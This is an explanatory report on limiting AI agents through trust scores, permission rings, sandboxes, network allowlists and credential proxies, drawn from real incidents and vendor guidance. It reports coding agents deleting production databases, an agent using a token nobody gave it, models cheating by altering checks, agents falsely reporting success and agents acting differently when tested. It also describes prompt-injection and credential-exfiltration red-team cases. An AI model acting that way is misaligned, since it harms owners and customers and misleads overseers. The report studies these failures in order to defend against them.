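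Even a perfectly worded survey of this kind would not yield a rate, because it counts firms. Suppose exactly half of firms had at least one incident in a year. If p is the chance that a task goes wrong and a firm's agents carry out n tasks, and the failures are independent, then:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.5

If half of the firms in a survey report at least one incident in a year, and each firm runs one agent doing 1,000 tasks a year, the chance of an incident per task is about one in 1,400. If each firm runs 50 such agents, the same survey result implies a chance of about one in 72,000. The share of firms reporting an incident can also rise while agents become more reliable. If those firms went from 50 agents to 500 and each agent became five times as reliable, the expected number of incidents would double, and the share of firms reporting at least one would rise from 50% to 75%.

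Companies that run agents for others, such as Replit and Cursor, are best placed to calculate a real rate because they can count both the sessions and the complaints.

### Cheating rates in controlled tests

In a controlled test, the testers know how many attempts they ran, so they can calculate how often a model cheats. In an invented example, they put two models through the same 25 scenarios, and model A cheats in 1% of runs and model B in 60%.

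With enough runs, chance or scoring details would be unlikely to explain a gap that large. A company choosing between the two models for unsupervised work should take it seriously.

Model B's 60% rate would apply only to tasks that offer some way to cheat. A test of cheating has to include such tasks, but much ordinary work doesn't offer a way to cheat. If an agent handles 1,000 jobs a day and one job in 100 offers a tempting shortcut, model A would cheat about once every ten days and model B about six times a day. If one job in 10,000 offered a shortcut, both models would cheat a hundredth as often. Each company would have to estimate what share of its own jobs offer a shortcut.

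An average over 25 scenarios can also hide differences between them. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and a model that cheated occasionally in all of them could get the same score. A company whose work resembled the one bad scenario would see far more cheating from the first model than from the second.

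In tests like these, cheating usually means reaching the required result by a route that the task rules out, such as altering the checks on a program instead of fixing the program. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it met an obstacle and used a key that nobody had given it. The July 2026 deletion was much less like cheating, because the agent confused a live database with a disposable one. A model that never cheated could still make that mistake. A cheating rate also doesn't measure harm. A faked test result may waste an afternoon, but cheating can also have effects outside the test, as in the laboratory incidents of summer 2026.

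### The boundary that was missing

Three of the deletions have enough detail to compare.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Website, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Building an app | A routine job in the test environment | Reworking web pages |
| Access | The app's only database | A token with authority over the whole hosting account | The live database, with permission to change its structure |
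| What stood between the agent and the live data | Instructions in capital letters | Written rules against destructive actions | No barrier |
| Damage | About 2,400 records, temporarily | Three months of bookings, for about three days | All 22 tables |
| What limited it | A rollback | The host's off-site backups | Backups and other sources, in part |

In all three cases, no technical barrier stopped an agent doing development work from destroying production data. Replit had never built one, and the website's developer had not set one up. PocketOS did have a separate test environment, but the token in a stray file gave the agent access to production. Separating the databases is not enough if the agent can find credentials for the production one. From what is known, the alleged deletion of 48,000 files also fits this pattern.

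Companies that told the agent to stay away from something relied on instructions. Clearer instructions might have helped, but Lemkin had already tried instructing his agent eleven times. An account without permission to delete would have stopped all three agents, regardless of what they had read or misunderstood.

Each owner recovered data from a copy that the agent had not destroyed. The Swedish producers, whose case involved no agent, lost their finished edit because the backup failed. Backups did not prevent any of the outages, though, and Monday's recovery came too late for the PocketOS customers who could not collect their cars on Saturday.

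Three cases are a small basis for a general rule, and they are not a random sample. All three involve deletions by coding agents, and owners notice deletions immediately. The damage may be less obvious when an agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person or approves a few hundred bad invoices. Stricter separation from production would not help much with those agents, because they work in production. The agent in Railway's own product also has to manage live services, so a company cannot simply keep it away from them. The company has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need someone's approval.

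## How is an agent given a trust level, and what does the level allow?

A trust level is a grade that determines which actions an agent may take and which resources it may use. A few grades are easier to apply and check than separate permissions for every agent. The hard part is deciding which grade an agent deserves, which a company can judge by the agent's past conduct, the text it is reading, or the harm its actions could do.

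These methods can give the same agent different grades. The shop's support agent could get a high grade for handling 1,000 emails without a mistake, but a low one because the next email may come from a fraudster.

### Trust earned by past conduct

Microsoft built the first method into the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software it released in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a policy gate, a program outside the model that allows or refuses each action before it runs. The toolkit also gives every agent a trust score from 0 to 1000. The score rises and falls with the agent's behaviour and determines its trust level.

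Microsoft calls the levels rings, after the privilege rings in computer processors that keep ordinary programs from using functions reserved for the operating system. A lower ring number means more power. A post by mosiddi on Microsoft's open-source blog, a week after the launch, gives default thresholds of 900, 700 and 400. Microsoft's draft specification *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (May 2026) sets different thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1.

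| Ring | What the agent may do | Score in the April post | Score in the May draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Read only, inside a sandbox | Below 400 | 0.60 or less |
| 2 | Use ordinary tools within its assigned scope | 400 to 699 | Above 0.60 |
| 1 | Use more powerful tools and coordinate other agents | 700 to 899 | Above 0.95, plus consensus |
| 0 | Anything, including changing the policies | 900 or more | No score is enough |

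The toolkit blocks Ring 2 agents from taking Ring 1 actions. Companies can change the thresholds and the number of rings. Microsoft's *Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (2026) explains that the designers did not rely on fixed roles, the usual way of giving staff permissions, because a role doesn't reflect how risky an action is, whether anyone can undo it, or whether the agent's trust has lapsed. With fixed roles, the shop's agent would still have the role "support" after a month of errors.

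Each ring also has technical limits. In the May draft, an agent in Ring 3 has no network connection and cannot start other programs, while one in Ring 2 can contact only listed addresses. Microsoft's tutorial *Execution Sandboxing* allows 10 tool calls a minute in Ring 3, 100 in Ring 2 and 1,000 in Ring 1. The tutorial's Ring 3 limit would cut the shop agent's 5,400 calls in 45 minutes to 450. It would still allow ordinary work, since 40 emails an hour need fewer than three calls a minute. But the May draft allows five calls a second in Ring 3, or 300 a minute. That limit would not affect the shop's agent, which never exceeds 120 calls a minute.

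### One agent's score, step by step

According to mosiddi, new agents start in Ring 3 and earn their way up, but the starting scores in Microsoft's other documents can place them higher. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) gives every new agent 500 points, which is Ring 2 by the April thresholds. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives 600 to an agent with a registered identity and a verified human sponsor, 450 to one without a sponsor, and 200 to one that the company merely discovered running. Only the last would start in Ring 3 under those thresholds. A company that took its thresholds from one document and its starting scores from another could unknowingly let every registered agent skip Ring 3.

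The toolkit's code for the programming language Rust, *agentmesh 3.2.2*, has the simplest scoring. An agent gains 10 points for a success and loses 50 for a failure, and its score shrinks by 5% an hour. Suppose the shop combines this scoring with the April thresholds and sets the starting score at 300, so that its agent begins in Ring 3.

| Event | Score | Ring | What the shop's agent may now do |
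|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 300 | 3 | Read orders and draft replies for staff |
| 10 emails go well | 400 | 2 | Issue refunds |
| 30 more go well | 700 | 1 | Direct other agents |
| One goes wrong | 650 | 2 | Issue refunds |
| 25 more go well | 900 | 0 | Change the refund limit itself |
| The shop closes for 60 hours | 41 | 3 | Read orders and draft replies for staff |

The table leaves out the hourly shrinkage while the agent is working, which would add a few emails to the number needed to move up. At 40 emails an hour, the agent still goes from reading orders to rewriting the refund policy in under two hours, although refunding kettles correctly is poor evidence that it should be allowed to rewrite the policy.

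Microsoft's later documents block or slow this route. Under the May draft, an agent cannot reach Ring 0 through its score, and a human engineer has to approve each operation there. The calibration guide caps gains at 50 points a day, so an agent would need at least twelve days to go from 300 to 900. It also requires seven days of observation before a promotion.

How far the score falls over the weekend also depends on the document. Scores decay because an agent is expected to keep showing that it deserves trust. In the calibration guide, decay begins only after a week without activity, so the agent would return on Monday with 900 points. Under the identity specification, it loses two points for every hour since its last good result, which would leave 780. The Rust code would leave 41. By the April thresholds, these scores put the agent in Ring 0, Ring 1 and Ring 3 respectively. A company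 should test these settings before relying on them, because if an agent loses its permissions every weekend, somebody will be tempted to switch the scoring off.

### Delegation can only narrow access

An agent can create another agent to do part of its work. Without a limit, a restricted agent could get around its restrictions by creating an unrestricted helper. The toolkit therefore lets an agent pass on only permissions it already holds, and the agent must list each one. If the support agent can read records and issue refunds, it can create a helper that only reads records. That helper can never issue a refund or create another agent that can.

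Under the calibration guide, a new helper also starts with a lower score than its creator, at 70% of the creator's score. An agent with 800 points would create a helper with 560, and a helper created by that helper would have 392, just low enough for Ring 3. Microsoft's identity specification also lets the creator set a ceiling on the helper's score, and every helper keeps the same human sponsor as its creator. Agents may send each other their scores, but Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) requires the receiving side to use the score in a central register instead.

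These rules stop access from growing, but they don't ensure that the original access was sensible. An agent with the shop's company-wide database key could still let a helper read all 200,000 customer records.

The May draft allows an agent that occasionally needs more power to move to a higher ring, for five minutes by default and an hour at most. According to the tutorial, the public preview of the toolkit refuses all such requests, so a company using that version has to raise the agent's level permanently or have somebody else do the work.

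### What a clean record can predict

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, even if nothing about the agent's work changes. If the true rate of serious errors is 3 in 1,000, the chance of handling 1,000 emails without one is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A clean run of 1,000 therefore suggests that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, but it can't show that the rate is close to zero. To show with similar confidence that the agent makes at most one serious error in 100,000 emails, the shop would need about 300,000 clean ones, which would take 300 days at 1,000 emails a day. The Rust scoring would take the agent from a score of 300 to the top of the scale after 70 successes.

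The calculation also assumes that future emails will resemble past ones. An attacker's email will not, so the agent's record of handling a thousand ordinary complaints about kettles is weak evidence of how it will respond to its first hidden instruction.

A change of task causes a similar problem because the toolkit uses one score for many kinds of work. In the calibration guide's settings for an ordinary company, 700 points are enough for an agent to deploy software to live systems, even if it earned them by looking up orders.

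The model an agent runs on can also change. Under the identity specification, an agent's record includes its name, keys, sponsor and permissions, but has no field for the model. If the shop replaced the model, the agent would keep its old score unless someone reset it. The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommend making agents prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This would help if someone had altered the agent's program, but it might not reveal that a supplier had updated a rented model. Resetting the score after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools would be safer, but agents that change every few weeks would then rarely reach the higher trust levels.

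Scores also depend on who decides whether a task succeeded. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents often reported success when they had failed. If the shop's system relied on agents' own reports, an agent that failed a task would gain points by reporting success instead of losing them by admitting the failure.

### One violation in a thousand

As mosiddi explains, the toolkit also restricts an agent automatically if more than 1% of its actions violate policy, until the agent recovers. Up to ten violations in 1,000 actions would not trigger this restriction, however serious they were, because deleting the customer table counts the same as opening one wrong record.

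Other parts of the toolkit are only slightly more sensitive. In the calibration guide, a violation takes 50 points off a component that makes up 35% of the total, so the overall score falls by 17.5 points. An agent with a perfect score would need six violations to drop below 900. The identity specification does scale its deductions by severity. The calibration guide also calls for immediate suspension when an anomaly puts an agent in quarantine, but according to the May draft, the toolkit's reference version records a quarantine without enforcing it.

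*Microsoft Cited My AI Security Framework* makes a broader complaint. *Microsoft Cited My AI Security Framework* is a newsletter post by the creator of the Agentic Trust Framework, a set of governance rules that the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2026. It claims that the toolkit checks individual actions but doesn't watch how an agent performs over time. The identity specification contradicts this, at least on paper. It requires a comparison between the agent's actions in the last hour and its actions over the last 30 days, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

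D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of the last hour's actions that were of type a, and q(a) is the share over the longer period. By default, a value of D above 0.5 raises an alert. Suppose refunds normally make up 20% of the support agent's actions. If they rise to 60%, D is about 0.38, which is too low to raise an alert. If they rise to 70%, D is about 0.58 and there is an alert. The check can therefore detect a change of habit, but it would miss a single disastrous action. For example, suppose the agent deletes a table, which it has never done before, as one of 100 actions in an hour. The specification replaces the zero in q(a) with a tiny number, and D comes to about 0.17.

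Microsoft reasonably replies that the policy gate should refuse the disastrous action whatever the agent's score. The 1% threshold then applies to blocked attempts, and one blocked attempt in 1,000 does no damage. Relying on the model's instructions instead would be worse. In adversarial tests of agents' tool use, Microsoft found that more than one in four attacks succeeded, and concluded that following instructions shouldn't by itself count as a security boundary.

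The reply depends on someone having written a rule that covers the action. The toolkit comes with sample rules, but mosiddi warns that companies must review and customise them and that no built-in set is exhaustive. The reply also depends on every action passing through the gate. The PocketOS agent deleted a disk by sending its hosting company a request with a token it had found. A gate with strict rules for database tools but none for web requests might have let that through. According to the newsletter post, Microsoft openly acknowledges that the toolkit governs what agents do within their software, not what happens on the computer underneath.

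The gate and the compliance part of the score also both miss harmful actions that the rules don't forbid. Snyk's fictional Indexer broke no policy while it buried security warnings, so its compliance would have been 100%. The score is more useful against an agent that keeps attempting things the gate refuses, because repeated refusals suggest that the agent has been taken over or has gone wrong. Lowering its level then removes other powers that the rules may not cover.

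A company could measure whether agents with high scores cause fewer serious incidents. It would record each agent's score, count the later incidents per thousand tasks, and see whether the relationship held after a change of model or task. Microsoft's calibration guide cites no data of this kind for its weights or thresholds. The launch post mentions more than 9,500 tests, but these tests check that the software works as its designers intended, for example that a failure lowers the score by 50 points. They don't show that an agent with 900 points is safer than one with 600. The newsletter post is an outside view, but it compares features instead of measuring results, and its writer has a framework and a book to promote. Until somebody publishes such measurements, the thresholds are best treated as design choices.

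### Trust set by what the agent reads

Brauchler, who leads AI security work at the consultancy NCC Group, argued in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, that we can trust a model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". This rule does not depend on the agent's track record. Because of prompt injection, anyone whose text the model reads could gain use of the powers it has been given.

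In one of Brauchler's examples, a user asks for the weather from an assistant that can also buy products and delete accounts. The weather service replies that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy its book 100 times. Once that reply is in the assistant's input, the assistant deserves only as much trust as the weather service, even though the user is honest and even if the assistant has always behaved well.

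The level therefore has to change during a conversation. Brauchler calls this dynamic capability shifting, in which the program around the model adds and removes tools according to whose text the model has read. In the example, the tools can restart a server, buy a product and summarise a profile. A developer's request might justify all three, while a customer's would justify the last two. After the model has read a stranger's text, only the summary tool would be reasonably safe. Low trust also spreads to any model that reads the first one's summary, because it inherits the stranger's influence. This includes any model used to check the first one for attacks.

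At the shop, the agent would lose its refund tool as soon as it opened a customer's email. The model could at most fill in a request with an order number and a reason, and ordinary code or a member of staff would decide whether to grant the refund. This is stricter than the $50 limit, which would sometimes let a fraudster get $50.

It is hard to know when an agent has read something untrusted. Suppose the shop runs the same agent every night, with no emails, to report on the day's orders. The agent still reads untrusted text, because customers typed the delivery notes. Brauchler proposes labelling all of a company's data by how far it can be trusted and adjusting the model's tools to match. A small shop could do this for a few tables, but a large company may not know who wrote much of its data.

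Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) turns a similar concern into a checklist. An agent should have no more than two of three properties in a single session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The shop's agent has all three, since it reads customers' emails, opens their records, and sends refunds and replies. The shop could have staff approve each refund and reply. It could remove the agent's access to the records and let it answer only general questions. Or it could replace email with a form on which customers choose their order and a reason from fixed lists, so that the agent no longer reads anything an attacker has written. Each option has a drawback, and having staff approve every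 refund and reply would use up most of the time the agent was meant to save.

The rule is easy to apply because it depends only on whether an agent has each property. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish a $50 refund from an unlimited one, or access to one record from access to 200,000.

Both rules also address only one cause of rogue behaviour, which is hostile instructions. Nobody has reported a hostile instruction in the Replit, PocketOS or website deletions. The agents were reading their owners' requests and files. Brauchler's method would rate these as fairly trustworthy, so it might have left the agents with all their tools. An agent that makes mistakes needs limits even when nobody is trying to misuse it.

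Microsoft has since moved towards this method. Its Agent Control Specification, an addition to the toolkit, lets the gate factor into its decisions what an agent has already accessed in a session. In Microsoft's example, a credential for Slack, a workplace messaging service, is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The program running the agent has to supply the record of the session, so anything missing from that record can't affect the gate's decision.

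### Trust set by what could go wrong

The third method is based on the task. In joint guidance released on 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

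An organisation that deploys an agent should introduce it in phases and increase its access and independence as experience accumulates. It should classify the agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They give system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need a human check. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person has to approve.

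It may seem odd to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and then set out a procedure for high-stakes actions. But a low-risk task can contain an occasional high-stakes action. Most of the shop's emails lead to a lookup and a small refund, and now and then one asks for $900 or for the deletion of an account. The agencies want controls that prevent an agent approved for the first kind of work from moving into the second by itself. For the shop, the result might look like this:

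| Action | What a mistake would cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the sender's order | Little, if the agent can open only that record | The agent |
| Refund up to $50 | $50, seldom recovered | The agent, with a daily cap |
| Refund more than $50 | Perhaps hundreds of dollars | Staff |
| Delete a customer's record | The record, and possibly a legal complaint | Staff; the agent has no tool for it |

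A request's row doesn't depend on the agent's history or on who wrote the email, so the method is useful against both honest mistakes and attacks. If the hosting company had enforced the approval requirement, PocketOS would have needed a person to approve the deletion of a disk, however reliable its agent had been.

Grading actions still takes judgement, although the May draft of Microsoft's toolkit automates it with a simple rule. Administrative actions need Ring 0, changes that nobody can undo need Ring 1, other changes need Ring 2, and actions that only read data need Ring 3. The rule therefore treats copying 200,000 customer records the same as reading one, even though nobody can undo a leak. Ring 3 has no network connection, which would make the data harder to send out, so the rule depends on that barrier holding. Nobody can undo sending an email either, so read literally, the rule would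 require a support agent to have Ring 1 to answer a customer. The calibration guide is less strict, with a requirement of 400 to 700 points, depending on how cautious the company is.

The agencies also recommend trust scoring, and advise lowering an agent's trust level when it behaves abnormally. A record justifies lowering trust better than raising it, because a few violations are strong evidence of a problem, while a clean month is only weak evidence of safety. The shop could set its agent's maximum trust level according to the stakes, then lower the level from there if the agent has a bad record or an untrusted email comes in.

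Phased deployment depends on deciding when an agent is ready for more independence, but the agencies are less confident about using tests to make that decision. They warn that current evaluation methods can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Some agents also behave differently when they are being tested.

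Low-risk actions can also combine into a high-risk one. The agencies note that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. Looking up an order and replying to an email are both routine at the shop, but together they let an agent send one customer's address to another. A company that grades each action separately would miss this risk, so it also has to check which actions an agent can combine.

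## How do sandboxes, network limits and separate credentials confine an agent?

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, running an internal security exercise, tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code harmful instructions. The instructions read like a routine task but included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent complied in 24 of 25 repeats. The instructions came from the agent's real user, so a trust level based on their source would have been high.

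A technical barrier that kept the agent from reading the credentials file would have prevented the leak, as would one that blocked the connection to the outside address.

### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

The simplest barrier is a restricted user account. Operating systems keep one user's private files from another, so a company can give the agent an account with access to only the project folder. The agent then can't read the developer's private files or change system settings. An ordinary account still lets the agent connect to the internet and read any file that is open to all users.

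Coding agents more often use an operating-system sandbox, which puts similar limits on one program and everything it starts. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux.

A container gives a program its own files and its own list of running programs, and hides the rest of the computer from it. But the container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the host and every other container on it. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, cites a flaw called Copy.Fail as a recent example. The chat service claude.ai runs its code in containers with an extra layer, gVisor, which handles many of a program's requests itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel.

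A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs the code it writes inside a virtual machine. In the original design, the machine could access only the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder on the host. Cowork can still ruin the files in the chosen folder, so Anthropic also lets users share a folder as read-only or without permission to delete.

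In its documentation, Anthropic rates gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent" if set up correctly, and says the strength of an ordinary container depends on its set-up. A container protects very little if it holds every key the developer owns. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* similarly warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox switched off, a malicious project could send out anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials.

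### Limits on outbound connections

An agent that can read secrets does much less harm if it can't send them anywhere. Many sandboxes therefore route outbound connections through a proxy, a program that allows only connections to approved destinations. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the files it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could undo the network limits.

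The approved list can be very short. OpenAI (2026) describes how its staff use Codex and gives a sample configuration that allows OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login service, blocks a text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Docker's *Policies* describes a broader "balanced" list of AI providers, code hosts, software package sites and common cloud services. Docker's strictest setting blocks all connections, including those to the company that supplies the model, until the user adds exceptions.

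The weakness of such a list is that it approves whole domains, and many people can use the same domain. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's own service to work, so that service was approved. An outside party reported a case in which files from a user's folder went to an attacker's account on the service. The virtual machine was not breached, and the list worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means granting every function available there. Its proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Docker's balanced list has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it approves code hosts and cloud services, where almost anyone can open an account.

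A sandbox can apply finer rules than a list of domains. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that operate a web browser, which applies its rules to the web requests the agent's clicks produce. A rule could allow comments on one page of a site and refuse everything else there. Somebody has to write these rules for each site, with information from the people who run it.

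### Credentials the agent never holds

A credential proxy lets an agent use a service without seeing the key:

1. The agent sends a request that contains no real key.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the request.
3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the service.
4. The service's answer goes back to the agent without the key.

A proxy can add the real credential to an agent's requests, so the agent doesn't have to hold it. Cloudflare offers this for its sandboxes, and the web version of Claude Code uses it for Git, the system that tracks changes to code. Claude Code's sandbox holds a limited credential for the proxy, which checks details such as whether the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch before adding the real one. Codex's cloud version more simply removes the secrets after setting up the environment and before the agent starts, which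 works only if the agent doesn't need them later.

If a proxy had held the Railway token, the PocketOS agent couldn't have found it in a file, but the database might still have been deleted. A proxy that held the same unrestricted token and forwarded every request to Railway would have attached the token to the deletion request too. Each key still needs narrow permissions, and the proxy has to send it only to the service it belongs to.

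McKerchar recommends a stricter version for a company's three to five most sensitive connections. The agent may only choose from a fixed list of functions and fill in their parameters, while a separate program holds the key and writes the request. The agent can then no longer try anything the list's author didn't foresee. McKerchar could not find any project that offered the whole arrangement ready-made.

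### Separate test and production environments

Replit's remedy after July 2025 was to keep the agent in a test environment with its own database, so that a mistaken deletion destroys only a copy. This separation fails if the test environment contains a production key, as the PocketOS case showed. It also doesn't protect confidentiality if the test database is a full copy of the real one, since 200,000 customer records are just as sensitive in a copy.

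Some agents have to work on live systems. Anthropic writes that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier. Read-only access prevents such agents from deleting data but not from disclosing it.

### One coding agent in four set-ups

Suppose the online shop from earlier sections has a coding agent that maintains its website. The table shows what the agent can reach directly in four invented set-ups.

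| | Laptop, no sandbox | Laptop with a sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files it can read | All the developer's files | All the developer's files | The project | The project |
| Files it can change | All the developer's files | The project | The project | The project |
| Keys it can read | Code, cloud and production database | The same | Test database | None |
| Outbound connections | Anywhere | None without approval | Anywhere | Code repository and package server |
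| Production database | Read, change, delete | Only if someone approves the connection | No key | No key and no connection |

In the second set-up, the agent can still read every key. Some sandboxes work this way by default because they restrict writing more than reading. If someone carelessly approved one network connection, the agent would have both the keys and a way to use them. OpenAI notes that administrators can make chosen files unreadable, which would stop the agent from reading the keys.

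The container holds few secrets, but it can send the shop's code and test data anywhere. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness from Amazon with a stricter rule, under which no single process may both read private data and send data out. A container step that can read private source code gets no network connection, and neither does any later step in the same plan.

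In the virtual machine, the proxy adds the repository's key, so the agent can submit code without holding a credential. The agent can still write bad code, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox that lets an agent change a project leaves the project's code at risk. If the shop releases that code without review, the agent can change what runs in production.

### Indirect reach

The agent in the virtual machine has no internet connection, but it can use services that do. Picture each system as a box, with an arrow to every system it can send requests or data to:

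- Coding agent → package server → internet
- Coding agent → code repository → release system → production website
- Coding agent → code repository → support agent → customers' inboxes

The last line assumes that the support agent reads help pages from the repository. Only two arrows leave the coding agent's box, and neither points to the internet or to production, so a review of the agent's own connections would pass it. To find everything the agent can reach, the shop has to follow the arrows through every shared service and check what a request to each one can make the next system do. For example, a package server that fetches any package an agent requests gives the agent some influence over outbound traffic, while one that supplies only stored, approved packages gives it very little.

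Text can travel along the same paths. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the successful instructions in the company's Slack to discuss them, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent had read the text. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) give three agents separate gVisor sandboxes, each with its own capabilities, and let them communicate through a shared chat server. The sandboxes keep the agents' files and programs apart, but one agent can still influence another through what it writes in the chat. McKerchar describes the same risk for agents that share a database or a store of memories.

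Shared credentials combine agents' blast radii more directly. Suppose the shop runs ten agents, each needing a different 20,000 of the 200,000 customer records, and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking every record its key can access. With ten separate keys, the expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × 20,000, or 2,000 records a year. With one shared key, any agent's failure exposes all 200,000 records. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, so the expected loss rises to about 19,000 records.

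A shared key also makes the ten agents look alike in the database's log, and cancelling the key stops all of them. Cowork instead gives each session its own limited token, which an administrator can cancel without locking out the user.

### An audit of a local agent's code

Many people run agents on their own computers with few of these barriers. In OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw, every stage runs with the user's full privileges, according to Zhang and colleagues. They took this weakness as the starting point for their June 2026 audit, but they audited only OpenClaw's code, so the counts below don't apply to the other two.

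They began with STRIDE, a standard checklist of threat types, and asked what untrusted data could cross each trust boundary and what powerful operation might follow. They then used the answers to write 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, two scanners that search source code for patterns that suggest a fault, without running the program.

To write and test the rules, the researchers collected all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They could recover usable faulty code for 446. Of these flaws, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The largest group, with 77 flaws, let someone bypass an authorisation check. The researchers wrote the rules from the 229 older advisories of those 446, then tried them once on the 217 newer ones.

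| Scanner | Newer flaws found with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The gain is large, but the scoring was lenient. A scanner got credit for finding a flaw if it flagged anything in a file that the repair later changed, so one that raised an alarm in every file would have scored 100%. On OpenClaw's current code, the new rules produced 3,473 warnings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. One reviewer checked 25 from each, and only six of the 50 matched the fault that the rule described.

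All six came from narrow rules, which Zhang and colleagues recommend using first. They suggest combining the broader rules with analysis of where data comes from and who owns each resource. They also suggest recording what the agent does when it runs, to help rank the warnings. They want developers to examine the agent's own code as well as the model's resistance to injection and the safety of add-ons, because faulty code can cause harm even when the model refuses every bad request.

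The number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws in OpenClaw. Even so, few owners can wait for developers to find the remaining flaws, and a container or virtual machine around the whole agent limits the harm they can do. OpenClaw can run its tools in containers, but McKerchar notes that the user has to switch this on, and quotes OpenClaw's warning that it is "not a perfect security boundary".

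### What coding agents offer, and its measured effect

Defaults differ widely between products. On a developer's own machine, Codex keeps the network off and allows changes only in the active project. Zed, a code editor, blocks network requests and changes outside the project, but lets its agent ask for temporary exceptions. Cursor's *Terminal* describes similar limits on the commands its agent runs. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a sandbox that is off by default. Once someone turns it on, an empty list of approved domains allows every domain. Cognition warns that network filtering in its Devin agent's sandbox is "currently unstable".

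Claude Code's sandbox is optional and covers only the commands the agent runs. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and its connections to outside tools run directly on the user's computer, so a company has to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine to confine them.

In the best-known measurement, Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. In February 2026, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland reported in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. By then, a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox. Anthropic counted permission prompts and Cursor counted stops, so the two percentages don't show that one sandbox is better. Neither company measured how much damage its sandbox prevented.

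Showing fewer permission prompts may improve safety, because people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but Anthropic also found that real users approve 97% of permission prompts.

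From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans default to auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous requests, far more than the testers did. In May, Anthropic described it as a layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". The new default makes the sandbox more important, since there is often no person to catch what the reviewing model misses.

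### Broken tools, set-up work and exceptions

Sandboxes break ordinary work in ways that are hard to predict. Betts and colleagues found that many commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic tests. When the sandbox blocked a command, Cursor's agent often repeated it without asking for more access. The developers had to rewrite the error messages to show which limit had caused the failure. They rejected virtual machines on macOS because they started slowly and used a lot of memory.

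Anthropic accepted those drawbacks for Cowork and ran into others. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside, leaving only code execution inside, and argues that this made little difference to security. Customers' security teams also found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

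Network lists need constant upkeep because every new service an agent uses needs an entry. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance for this reason. An agent that does open-ended research also can't work from a short list. McKerchar suggests that companies start by logging connections without blocking any, to learn which ones their agents need. Until a company starts blocking connections, the log can record a leak but can't stop it.

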